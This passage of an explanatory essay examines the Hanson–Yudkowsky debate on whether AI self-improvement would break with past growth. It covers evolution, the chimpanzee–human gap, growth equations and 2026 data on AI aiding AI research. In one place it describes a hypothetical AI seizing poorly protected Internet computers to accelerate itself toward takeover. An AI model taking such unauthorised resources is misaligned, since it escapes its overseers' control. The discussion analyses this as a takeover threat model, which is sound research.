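Yudkowsky also argued that such changes are rare because evolution cannot plan. A change that would speed up evolution in a thousand generations will disappear unless it also helps its carriers within the next few, so biologists cannot explain the origin of sex just by saying that it speeds up evolution. Human designers can work toward distant benefits, and Yudkowsky thought a creative biologist could come up with five great improvements to evolution in five minutes.

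Hanson had already raised a different obstacle in chapter 12, that a system free to change its own workings still needs the wisdom to improve them. The rarity of such changes in evolution is weak evidence about this obstacle, because evolution was not a deliberate attempt to make them.

### Sex and the speed of adaptation in yeast

Yudkowsky wrote that he would be surprised to learn that sex had no effect on the speed of evolution. McDonald, Rice and Desai (2016), in *Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution*, tested whether it has an effect in baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. They raised 6 sexual and 12 asexual populations, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells, for about 1,000 generations. Every 90 generations they made the sexual populations mate, using drugs and withholding nutrients to kill nearly all the cells that had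 not mated. One sexual population ended at generation 900 because of technical failures.

The sexual populations adapted significantly faster (p < 0.001). Each consisted of two groups that came together to mate, so mixing alone might have helped. To check, the researchers raised six more asexual populations, each made of two groups that mixed every 90 generations but did not mate. These adapted no faster than twelve unmixed ones (p = 0.8). The advantage must therefore have come from the exchange of genes.

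DNA sequencing of four populations of each kind showed how it worked. In asexual yeast, every mutation stays attached to the others in its lineage. Lineages with different helpful mutations have to compete, and one of the mutations is lost. Harmful mutations can also spread through the whole population if they share a cell with a very helpful one, and McDonald and colleagues found several that had. Sex separates mutations, so selection can keep the good ones and discard the rest. The researchers found only one mutation harmful to the original strain that had spread through an entire sexual population, and it helped the evolved yeast that carried it.

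The results fit Yudkowsky's division very well. The researchers kept population sizes and conditions as equal as they could, so the two kinds of yeast had similar resources, but the sexual yeast made faster progress. The experiment also illustrates his point about wolves. The researchers diluted the cultures every day to limit their numbers, so someone who only counted cells would have missed the difference between the two kinds.

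*Does Sex Speed Up Evolutionary Rate and Increase Biodiversity?* (Melián, Alonso and colleagues, 2012) reports that most studies find faster evolution with sex, although some evidence points the other way. McDonald and colleagues started each population from a single clone, which is unusual in nature. However, *Embracing Complexity*, a review of yeast experiments that began with genetically varied populations, also concludes that sex makes adaptation more efficient.

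The asexual yeast also adapted, and the advantage of sex was far smaller than the 60-fold and 250-fold jumps in Hanson's series, so these results don't amount to a new epoch. The experiment confirms that changing the optimization process can speed it up, but it gives no reason to expect an enormous effect.

### What Yudkowsky thought he could predict

Yudkowsky replied to the rejoinder that he used his theory to make predictions about AI only when the question looked easy. His theory had many unknown quantities that he could not eliminate, such as how much faster evolution works in a larger population. He said he might have to discard the theory if Hanson had a simpler causal theory that fitted the data. But he did not think a series of growth modes was a causal theory, because it recorded speed-ups without showing what had produced them.

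Yudkowsky's main point in chapter 14 was that natural selection and human brains had achieved what they had without recursion, so a process with recursion should achieve far more. This partly answers Hanson, because if recursion is new, the modest effects of sex or writing do not set a limit on what it could do. But they cannot show that its effect would be large either, so the argument has to rest on how a self-improving AI would work. In his closing comment, Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations might well be bigger than others on average, but thought their effect also depended on many other things, such as how many new designs they open up.

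Yudkowsky's defence against the historical tests also creates a problem for his own forecast. He explained the missing speed-ups by arguing that a "very long process", with complications at every step, lies between better optimization and visible power. A self-improving AI would also have to turn better designs into working machines, money or weapons before it could take over the world. To expect a takeover within weeks, he needed a reason to think that this process, which had been slow and unreliable throughout history, would suddenly become short.

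## What the step from chimpanzees to humans shows

Yudkowsky had one historical example of a fairly small change in minds leading to an enormous change in power. Chimpanzees and humans shared ancestors until a few million years ago, but only humans have been to the Moon. He took this as a sign that improvements to a mind can have far larger effects than they seem likely to. Hanson thought the example mostly showed what a species can do once its members learn from each other.

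### A small change with a large effect

"Surprised by Brains", chapter 18 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, is a dialogue between two observers who have seen the whole history of the universe but never an intelligence. They argue about new creatures called humans. The Believer thinks brains with language might design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic replies that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without designing any.

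The Skeptic also asks why chimpanzees should fall behind, since they share 95% of their genome with humans and so ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer has several guesses, such as a hidden threshold or a kind of compound interest on learning, but no real answer. Even the Believer is far too cautious. His boldest forecast is that, a billion years on, brains will design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

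Readers know how the story ends, so the Believer has an easy time. The dialogue shows that a sensible-sounding appeal to past experience could have failed badly on one occasion, though it can't show how often such appeals fail. The argument behind it, which Yudkowsky had begun in chapter 11, has four premises:

1. Natural selection acted on human ancestors with roughly constant power.
2. In a few million years, it changed their brains only modestly.
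3. Each further gain in intelligence did not take exponentially more time or brain tissue than the one before.
4. The result was a vast increase in power over the world.

Yudkowsky concluded that modest improvements in a mind's design can have very large returns, which is one reason he expected so much of a system that could improve itself.

Yudkowsky was less sure what had happened in the human case. In chapter 35 he wrote that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" a critical threshold, where a few final changes turn a passable mind into a far more powerful one. But he noted that the two species had also evolved separately for long enough to allow a cascade of improvements. He guessed that understanding others had led to understanding oneself, then to language, and then to politics, which rewarded people for outwitting each other. He also thought human ancestors might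 simply have become more curious. If so, programmers could give an AI that motive from the start, making it more effective early on without a later jump. He acknowledged that the comparison might not apply to AIs that people build.

### How different the brains are

Genetic estimates usually put the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at six or seven million years ago, a little earlier than the five million Yudkowsky used. The average human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and the average chimpanzee brain just under 400, a ratio of about 3.5, which Yudkowsky rounds up to four. The human cortex, the folded outer layer that carries out much of the brain's planning and reasoning, has about 16 billion neurons, two to three times as many as a chimpanzee's.

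The 95% figure for shared DNA depends on what one counts, and it is closer to 99% if one compares only single letters in stretches that line up. Neither percentage is a good guide to ability, since a small change to a genome can have large effects, and Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that the DNA chimpanzees don't share with people probably concerns the brain more than the body. He put more weight on anatomy. Human and chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas, though some are larger in humans.

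The second premise is therefore sound if it refers to the brain's visible structure. But a scan can't show how much the circuits inside those areas have changed. In his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky says that most of the difference is almost certainly in the brain's algorithms. An organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so he reasons that if a larger brain had been enough, the path from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, would probably have been much shorter.

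### What the growth of the brain implies

The report's section "Returns on Brain Size" makes a more careful case for the third premise. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets the brain do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth very little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy for something else, such as its immune system. But human ancestors' brains became more efficient and larger at the same time.

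Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on lighting because each dollar buys more light. He infers that larger brains kept improving thinking, and that better thinking kept helping people survive and reproduce.

A simple model makes the inference more exact. Let *s* be the size of the brain and *e* its efficiency, so that *es* is the amount of thinking it does. Thinking brings a benefit B(es), and each unit of brain costs *c*. Selection should then favour the size at which one more unit of brain is worth exactly what it costs:

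e·B′(es) = c

If the benefit is the logarithm of *es*, the best size is 1/c regardless of efficiency. Greater efficiency favors a larger brain only if the benefit levels off more slowly than a logarithm, and favors a smaller one if it levels off faster. So if brains grew because they became more efficient, the benefits of thinking leveled off more slowly than a logarithm. This counts against the "intelligence fizzle", a scenario in Yudkowsky's report in which an AI gets only logarithmic returns on its efforts to improve itself.

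But brains could also have grown because *c* fell. Tools and cooking made food easier to get and digest, so early humans could support larger brains even if thinking was no more useful than before.

The size of the change is even less informative. Suppose the benefit is (es)ᵇ, where e is efficiency, s is brain size and b is between 0 and 1. The best size then rises in proportion to e^(b/(1−b)). For the brain to become four times as large, efficiency would have to rise about 262,000-fold if b is 0.1, fourfold if b is 0.5, and by only 17% if b is 0.9. Yudkowsky himself says that we can learn "very little quantitatively" about returns from brain growth.

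Yudkowsky infers that intelligence does not always require exponentially more hardware, because the step from chimpanzees to humans did not need a brain a hundred times as large. He also infers that a brain 25% larger than average can't be enough for superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. The mathematician John von Neumann, his usual example of extreme human ability, did not seem to need a head even twice the normal size. Yudkowsky's main lesson for AI is that a system might improve a great deal on existing computers. This is plausible, but it leaves open how hard it would be to find the better algorithms.

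### Whether each gain became harder

Yudkowsky based his claim that intelligence had not become harder to improve on the intervals between early human species. In the report he considers the objection that if someone picks three fossils, the intervals between them, 3.2 million years and then 1.8 million, mean nothing unless the improvements were of similar size. He answers, with what he admits is some hand-waving, that brain size, tools, campfires and throats suited to speech all seem to have changed at a steady or slightly rising pace.

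Yudkowsky also argues from humans' lack of competitors. Many species are poisonous, but none has poison so much better than the rest that it dominates them. If intelligence had become harder and harder to improve, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have nearly caught up.

Human ancestors did have close competitors. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours and lived until about 40,000 years ago. The gap between humans and chimpanzees looks so wide partly because every species in between has died out.

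There is also a selection effect, which Yudkowsky acknowledges. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves belongs to a lineage in which it did, and will look back on a history in which progress seems fairly easy, even if almost every lineage gets stuck.

The first premise is the weakest of the four, and Yudkowsky himself revised it. He came to think that selection for intelligence had almost certainly increased, because as early humans did more interesting things with their brains, success depended more on having a better brain. If so, stronger selection could explain the slight acceleration in brain growth, and each unit of selection may have brought only a steady return.

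He still thought that returns could not have fallen very far. He argued from population genetics that brains would have stopped evolving if the benefit of each improvement had shrunk to almost nothing. If a mutation raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s*, its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2*s*, and spreading takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 10,000, a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading and takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years if a generation is 25 years. A 0.1% advantage has a 0.2% chance and takes about 460,000 years.

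This sets a minimum for how much each improvement helped people reproduce, but a small improvement in thinking can have a large effect on reproduction. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection, in which everyone wants the cleverest mate, even if the difference is slight. Culture could have the same effect. As a group accumulates know-how, a child who learns a little better gains access to much more of it. So evolution could have kept favouring better brains even as real improvements became harder to find. In that case, an AI trying to improve itself would not get the same returns.

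### A very slow takeover

Hanson agreed that humans had outcompeted every other species, but he measured the event by its effect on growth rates. In his record, the arrival of humans raised the growth rate by about as much as farming and industry did, although his estimate of that jump depends on the doubtful comparison with animal brains.

Hanson's observation about timing is more secure. In chapter 59, he wrote that whatever first set humans apart made the number who could live on the same land grow faster, but did not immediately raise that number. The growth was extremely slow by modern standards. At the rate in his growth record, the first 10,000 or so humans gained about one person every 36 years, so someone who watched them for a lifetime would have seen nothing that resembled a takeover.

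Hanson attributed humans' eventual success to culture. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language let humans pass on more precise knowledge, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more uses for it. He thought culture brought only minor benefits until there was enough to support it. On this account, the first humans needed to accumulate *content* (the knowledge and skills that a brain acquires), but needed no great improvement in the brain's *architecture* (its general design).

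At Jane Street, Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees already have plenty of content of their own. They can draw tasty ants out of a nest with a branch, which most people can't do, but there is no science in which they outperform humans. He also described Kanzi, an ape who picked up many human symbols as an infant while watching researchers try to teach them to his mother. Kanzi was remarkable, but he did not go on to become a scientist. (Yudkowsky called him a chimpanzee, but he was a bonobo, a closely related species.)

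Hanson gave another reason why chimpanzees do not take part in the human economy. People have domesticated very few animals, and most others refuse to take orders even when they are clever enough to understand them. He thought there would be many jobs for obedient chimpanzees.

Disobedience may explain why chimpanzees don't do simple jobs, but it doesn't explain well why Kanzi, who lived among people and learned from them, still fell short of human abilities. His case suggests that exposure to human culture is not enough without a brain able to absorb it. This partly supports Yudkowsky, but the missing ability could be either general reasoning or something narrower, such as a talent for learning from others.

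Yudkowsky also disputed that the human takeover had been slow, because he compared it with the pace of natural selection. Two million years is short by that standard, though Hanson was also right that it is a long time for a takeover.

### Learning from other people

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich developed the case for culture at length in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argued that people are not especially good at surviving by their own wits and depend on know-how that no single person could have invented. Some of his best-known examples are European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. In his account, culture also shaped human bodies and brains by favoring people who were better at learning from others.

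A simple calculation shows how culture could turn a small difference between brains into a vast difference in power. Suppose each generation discovers an amount of knowledge *d* and retains a fraction *f* of what its parents knew. The total then settles at

K = d/(1 − f)

If each generation retains 90% of the previous generation's knowledge, the total settles at ten times what one generation can discover. At 99%, it settles at a hundred times. A modest improvement in learning from others therefore makes the group ten times as knowledgeable, even though nobody has become better at making discoveries. If nothing is lost, knowledge can grow without limit.

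In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding (2020) concludes from such differences in language and culture that the gap in understanding and technology was, in an important sense, a step from zero to one, which can't happen again. He argues against the popular idea that AI will be to people what people are to chimpanzees. People already have language and accumulate knowledge, so an AI could not gain the same advantage over them by acquiring these abilities.

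Yudkowsky had considered an argument of this kind in his 2013 report. He first replied that people may be only just over the threshold, since they have to put their thoughts into words and every child starts from almost nothing, while AIs might copy whole skills from one another. But he then objected that the first step in sharing knowledge could matter more than all the later ones. A thousand people who share a little knowledge might outdo a hundred million who share none, but a thousand who share everything might not outdo a hundred million who share a little.

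He also pointed to the printing press, which seemed to bring gains well beyond those of writing. Such gains would be unexpected if speech had been the only threshold. The evidence is mixed, since literacy explained little of the growth of industry across English counties.

He also replied, more generally, that every improvement happens only once. Nobody can invent the steam engine twice, but people went on to invent other things. He was willing to believe that human ancestors had crossed important thresholds, but was "extremely skeptical" that no others lay ahead. An AI might, for example, expand onto more computers or rewrite its own code.

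This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the human level is the limit. It does not show that the next gain would be as large as the last, which one must assume to infer the power of a superintelligence from the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In the simple model, a change in *f* alone could account for the whole gap. People who can write, print and store data already lose little of their most useful knowledge, so an AI would have to surpass them mainly by making discoveries faster (a higher *d*). The chimpanzee comparison can't show how much higher *d* could go, because nobody knows how much of the gap came from *d*.

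The way people train AI weakens the comparison further. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to arguments that expect an AI to leap ahead during training because human civilization leapt ahead of evolution. An AI system keeps what it has learned from one round of training to the next, instead of losing it as an animal does at death, and current systems start by learning from a huge amount of human writing. The beginning of culture is therefore unlikely to be a sudden change for them.

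### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano raised a different objection in his 2018 blog post *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees that were better at technology, science or accumulating culture, because those abilities did little for a chimpanzee. There could therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three but went unselected for millions of years. Once human ancestors began to benefit from such abilities, selection quickly produced the easy improvements. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by much less.

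The researcher Richard Ngo quoted this argument at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) and named it the "changing selection pressures argument". He was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little engagement. The wiki page *Changing selection pressures argument* describes what it implies for AI. Developers will always be selecting for something like scientific ability, so what they select for will not change suddenly. They should find the easy improvements as they go, and progress should be fairly continuous. An AI at the level of a chimpanzee would already do useful work, because its developers would have built it to do so.

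If Christiano is right, the first premise fails. Selection for survival can be constant while selection for intelligence changes, and human ancestors may have advanced quickly because they were gaining improvements that selection had not favored in earlier apes. Yudkowsky himself held that selection for intelligence had increased, which puts him closer to Christiano than his original argument did.

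Someone who expects a sudden jump can still reply that developers may want an improvement without finding it. A commenter on the forum post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* thinks such changes probably existed, since humans evolved somehow, and that the real question is whether AI developers would miss similar changes in their own systems. They might, if they all worked on the same few designs or if a useful change looked worse at first. Christiano's argument is a good reason to expect fewer neglected improvements in AI than in apes, but there could still be some.

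### From the size of the gap to the speed of the change

The comparison between chimpanzees and humans gives Yudkowsky fairly good support for the claim that large differences in power don't require very different or enormously larger brains. This holds even if most of the difference in power comes from culture, because something about human brains made that culture possible. The comparison also makes it unlikely that more intelligence stops being useful just above the chimpanzee level. It is much weaker evidence about how useful more intelligence would be above the human level, where there are no examples.

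The step from chimpanzees to humans was not a fast takeover, since the brain took millions of years to change and culture took at least hundreds of thousands more to give humans control of the planet. Yudkowsky knew this, and expected AI to move quickly because of what computers can do. In chapter 35, he contrasted a fivefold increase in brain size over five million years with an AI that might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

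The simple model of culture shows why the human case can't settle the matter. If each generation starts to retain 99% of its parents' knowledge instead of 90%, the group needs 69 generations to get halfway to its new level. A human generation takes about 25 years, so this takes about 1,700 years. If machines could learn, make discoveries and pass everything on in a day, the same 69 rounds would take ten weeks. If each round required a year of experiments, the 69 rounds would take 69 years.

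## Whether AI that improves AI breaks with earlier growth

In June 2008, just after Hanson had set out his outside view, Yudkowsky listed four things that he expected from an intelligence explosion and that the human economy had never had:

1. "fully wraparound" recursive self-improvement
2. thought at the speed of transistors
3. molecular manufacturing, which would build things with molecular precision
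4. one mind making another mind with motives it has chosen

Yudkowsky said that any one of them would invalidate a comparison with the economy, at least one strong enough to predict the next doubling time. Hanson replied that economies had always improved their means of improving, so AI would continue an old process.

### An old process or a new one

One reader sided with Hanson, pointing out that people already improve themselves. Someone who overcomes a bias gets better at telling good ways of overcoming biases from bad ones, yet nothing extraordinary had come of this. Another reader answered that reading a blog is very different from rewriting your own source code. Yudkowsky agreed that "fully wraparound" was the key phrase, since people cannot redesign the brain, their protected meta level.

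Yudkowsky based his case for faster thought on the speeds of neurons and processors. By his figures, a neuron fires at best about a hundred times a second, while a processor in 2008 could carry out two billion steps a second, one after another, which is 20 million times as many. This ratio overstates how much faster a machine would think, because the brain does a huge number of things at once, but Yudkowsky suspected that the brain needs this parallel work mostly to make up for its slow neurons. He guessed that a medium-sized cluster of computers could think much faster than a person if somebody wrote the right program, which nobody knew how to do.

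He did not explain in his list why chosen motives would affect growth, but chapter 37 of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book contains a clue. Yudkowsky writes that he would pay strangers to do a dozen things for him if the transactions were untaxed and he could trust them as much as he trusts himself, and he blames unemployment above all on lack of trust. An economy of minds built to be trustworthy would presumably avoid many of the losses caused by distrust.

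Hanson had particular doubts about molecular manufacturing. In chapter 34 he noted that manufacturers use much expensive skilled labour because they don't know how to automate it. He therefore thought it far from obvious that fully automated manufacturing could come before full AI. If it came only after full AI, it would be a consequence of AI and hardly a separate reason to expect a jump.

Hanson replied more generally that human systems have always had many ways to improve themselves, and that much of progress has consisted of finding better methods and inputs for this. He said manufacturing, too, had slowly been gaining molecular precision. In his view, Yudkowsky wrote as if such improvements would suddenly replace the old system, when they had long been part of it.

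This is hard to dispute as history. But Hanson addressed only self-improvement and manufacturing, not faster thought or chosen motives. A very old feedback loop can also become much stronger. Hanson put the question more carefully when the subject came up again in December, under chapter 33. He said that growth through one channel had opened up other channels before, and that the question was how closely those cases resembled an AI that gets better at changing its own design. Yudkowsky thought the AI's feedback loop was a different type, and that extending past trends to it was like extrapolating a bird's flight to outside the atmosphere.

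### Chip designers who run on their own chips

In chapter 41, Yudkowsky returns to bonds to distinguish weak feedback from strong. A friend who earns $100,000 a year buys a single bond that pays $500 a year, which raises his earnings only once. Yudkowsky then imagines giving the friend a $10,000 windfall. If it hardly changes how fast he earns in later years, the feedback is weak.

He then applied this test to Moore's law, which he took to mean that computing power doubles about every 18 months. A reader had argued that this growth was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or with sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change by about a month either way, because he didn't think a lack of computing power was holding the engineers back. He had never worked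 at Intel and invited corrections from anyone who had.

Next he supposed that the engineers were brain emulations running on the newest chips they had designed. The first doubling takes 18 months. After that they think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work takes nine months by an ordinary calendar, and the 18 months after that take four and a half:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. If the engineers moved to better chips continuously, instead of once per doubling, the limit would come after about 26 months. Yudkowsky wrote the continuous version as

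dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

where y is the time the engineers have spent thinking, e^y is the speed of their chips, and C is the date at which both become infinite. In this world, faster chips make an enormous difference. If someone gave the engineers chips from six doublings ahead, everything they did would speed up 64-fold.

Yudkowsky accepted that the laws of physics rule out infinite speed. He also allowed that the engineers might do ten years of research without producing faster chips. If this stall began after eight doublings, when the engineers were thinking 256 times as fast as people, those ten years would last only about two weeks for the rest of the world.

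The argument depends on what has driven Moore's law. Yudkowsky pointed out that the records are equally consistent with chips improving with calendar time or with engineers' thinking time, because the two have always passed together. Thinking time is clearly the more plausible cause. But in chapter 38 he mentions another reading of the same records, in which investment in research and factories has also grown exponentially, so each doubling needs more work than the last.

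This weakens the result, but the acceleration disappears only if the effort put into chip research had been doubling as fast as the chips themselves. Suppose it had been doubling every six years. Each doubling of chip speed would then need about 19% more work than the one before, and the emulated engineers would finish it in 59% of the previous time instead of 50%. The total time for all the doublings would still be finite, at about 44 months.

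A more serious difficulty is that Yudkowsky assumed robots and sensors would speed up along with the engineers. If the engineers spent nine of the first 18 months waiting for machines that never got faster, no doubling could take less than nine months. They would soon settle into steady growth about twice as fast as before, which looks much more like one of Hanson's growth modes than an explosion.

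Yudkowsky said that the scenario was not "the tiniest bit realistic". The engineers in it become faster but no smarter, so it also left out what interested him most. He wanted only to show that engineers who run on computers are in a very different position from engineers who use them.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought Yudkowsky used "recursive" to mean both accelerating growth and a loop in which each kind of growth encourages the next. He argued that nobody can assume a particular case is recursive in the first sense, even when sped-up researchers study how to speed up, and that many loops that are recursive in the second sense do not accelerate. He also called the chip model "extremely stark" because it left out the items usually included in even the simplest standard growth models.

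Yudkowsky answered that recursion is a difference between a system before and after its rate of progress comes to depend on the level it has reached. A formula for progress over time, y = F(t), then becomes dy/dt = F(y). For example, y = t² becomes dy/dt = y².

The example shows that the substitution is a strong assumption. Something that grows as the square of time grows by a smaller percentage each year, but its recursive version reaches infinity at a definite date. Although the mathematics is correct, it is an open question whether an actual AI would justify the substitution. Hanson also noticed that the substitution is all or nothing, so he could not see how Yudkowsky could call the team of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart "not recursive enough".

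Yudkowsky then returned to his test of whether giving Intel more or less computing power would change progress tremendously or only by a small fraction. Hanson replied that he did not know how large a change counted as "tremendous." He thought a very simple model might define it, but he didn't see how to apply that definition to realistic models.

In an earlier paper on growth with machine intelligence, Hanson had used a model based on learning by doing, one of the simplest ideas in growth theory, in which workers become more productive with practice. Yudkowsky objected that the model's machine workers became cheaper over time but never thought faster than people. Hanson said that economists usually represent labour by a single quantity, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think.

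That is reasonable for many purposes, but some steps in research must follow one another. Yudkowsky cited the saying among software managers that nine women cannot have a baby in one month, and he thought a hundred times as many researchers would achieve much less than the original group working a hundred times as long. Emulations that think faster could therefore speed up research in a way that hiring more people can't. Hanson's complaint still applies to the chip model, which allows for faster thought but holds almost everything else constant.

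### Three kinds of growth

The equation that described Yudkowsky's soft-takeoff keyhole can also describe Hanson's growth modes, if a constant k sets the pace:

dI/dt = k·I^r

I is the system's ability and r is the strength of the feedback. The table shows what happens if I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year.

| r | Ability after t years | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
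| 1/2 | (1 + 0.05t)² | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | e^(0.1t) | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

In the last row, ability becomes infinite after ten years. Yudkowsky's chip designers belong in this row because the speed of their chips grows at a rate proportional to the square of that speed.

Hanson's growth modes all have an r of 1, so a transition to a new mode raises only k. An economy that doubles every 15 years has a k of about 0.046 a year, and one that doubles every month has a k of about 8.3, but each keeps doubling at a steady interval. Yudkowsky expected r to be above 1 once an AI could do AI research, though he thought real progress would have jumps and bottlenecks that no such equation could capture.

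Economists who study research have found r to be below 1 in most industries. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply these economists' methods to AI. They measure feedback by an *elasticity*, the percentage by which an output changes when an input rises by 1%. If existing technology has an elasticity above 1 in producing new technology, growth accelerates by itself. This threshold is the dividing line Hanson had asked for. They note that the elasticity is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required more and more research effort.

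This finding means that growth could have looked exponential for a long time even if the feedback from technology to further technology was fairly weak. If r is 1/2, then once technology is 100 times as advanced, keeping the same percentage growth takes ten times as much research effort. The world has kept growth steady by training more researchers and spending more on them.

I think this is the best argument for a break. Until now, better technology has not directly produced more researchers. If AI systems can do the research, progress in AI also increases the supply of researchers, which adds to r. Starting from an r of 1/2, growth would accelerate if each 1% improvement in AI raised total research effort by more than half a percent. The next stage could therefore accelerate even if Hanson is right that past growth was steady and that tools had always improved tools.

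### The nuclear pile and EURISKO

Yudkowsky also argued that feedback can have a threshold. In Fermi's reactor, the radiation kept growing once each atom that split caused more than one other to split, on average. Fermi had calculated that this would become possible between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have put the students of the University of Chicago in danger.

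In chapter 35 Yudkowsky uses the pile to explain how an AI might cross such a threshold without any new insight. He imagines an AI improving itself so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. It then rents many more computers, or takes over poorly protected ones on the Internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would shrink to five. Each later improvement would also apply to far more hardware, and so would be more likely to lead to others, much as a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus in a larger pile of uranium.

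Fermi's pile illustrates a threshold well, but not the growth Yudkowsky expected after it. Once the pile was running, its radiation doubled at a constant interval of two minutes, which is growth with an r of 1 in the equation above. Yudkowsky also thought that human knowledge had already passed the same threshold, with each discovery leading on average to more than one other, yet knowledge had grown without exploding.

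Another of his examples shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round. In a sphere of plutonium that an accident has made *prompt critical*, so that the reaction no longer has to wait for neutrons released after a delay, radiation can double in a tenth of a second. Each split can cause an average of 1.0006 further splits, the same as in Fermi's reactor, so both need about 1,156 rounds to double. But a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average in Fermi's reactor, and it lasts less than a ten-thousandth of a second in the plutonium.

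For growth to accelerate, an AI's rounds of self-improvement would have to keep getting shorter, or each improvement would have to lead to a growing number of others. Yudkowsky expected this to happen once the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. At that stage, he said, it could rewrite both its own code and a standard AI textbook.

EURISKO, the program that revised its own rules of thumb, stalled well short of that stage. Yudkowsky argued that it was so much weaker than the people who built it that it could push itself only a little further, and that at each level it could find only a limited number of improvements before running out.

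Both reasons are plausible, but the second would worry anyone who expects an explosion, because a more capable AI might also run out of improvements. Yudkowsky thought it would keep finding new ones because it would understand what it was doing. EURISKO cannot confirm this, because its stalling is consistent with his theory if it was below the threshold, and equally consistent with Hanson's doubts.

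Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways in which even a capable AI could stall after a spurt. First, it might speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Further progress on that process then barely lowers the total. Second, some improvements have a natural ceiling. A program that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become only twice as efficient.

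### What AI contributes to AI research

By 2026, people no longer had to rely on EURISKO as an example of AI helping to improve AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to working with agents that write and edit entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

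Lines of code are a weak measure of progress because agents can write a lot of code that matters little. Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices about the next step in AI research with those of its human researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. These figures come from the company that sells the model. But Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

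OpenAI's figures mostly measure how much AI its researchers use. In a chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison (2026) guessed that the rise was steepest when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers probably would not spend so much on something useless, but the chart does not show how much more they discovered.

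Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for growth to accelerate by itself. Their condition is

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

The *return to research* is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort. Its estimated value is 1, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability had been falling by two-thirds each year while research inputs roughly tripled. The estimate measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score based on many AI tests, and puts the effect of better algorithms at 6.5. The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

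The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers had estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. If all of this gain came over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become more than nine times as productive. The true figure is probably under 9% per point, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain, and engineering is only part of research. In a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Over 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point.

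The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three times. If research inputs still triple each year, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

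An average over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If, for illustration, productivity doubled over the last four points, each of those points raised it by about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is increasing. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model with its own version of Fermi's threshold. In that model, a system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and rapid progress can also occur below it. So neither today's fast progress nor the lack of an obvious acceleration can show whether AI has passed the threshold.

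Two of the economists behind the calculation call it "very loose". In a note for METR (2026), they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Some people use it to mean any feedback from AI to better AI, others to mean only feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others to mean AI that improves itself without people. Hanson complained about much the same ambiguity in 2008.

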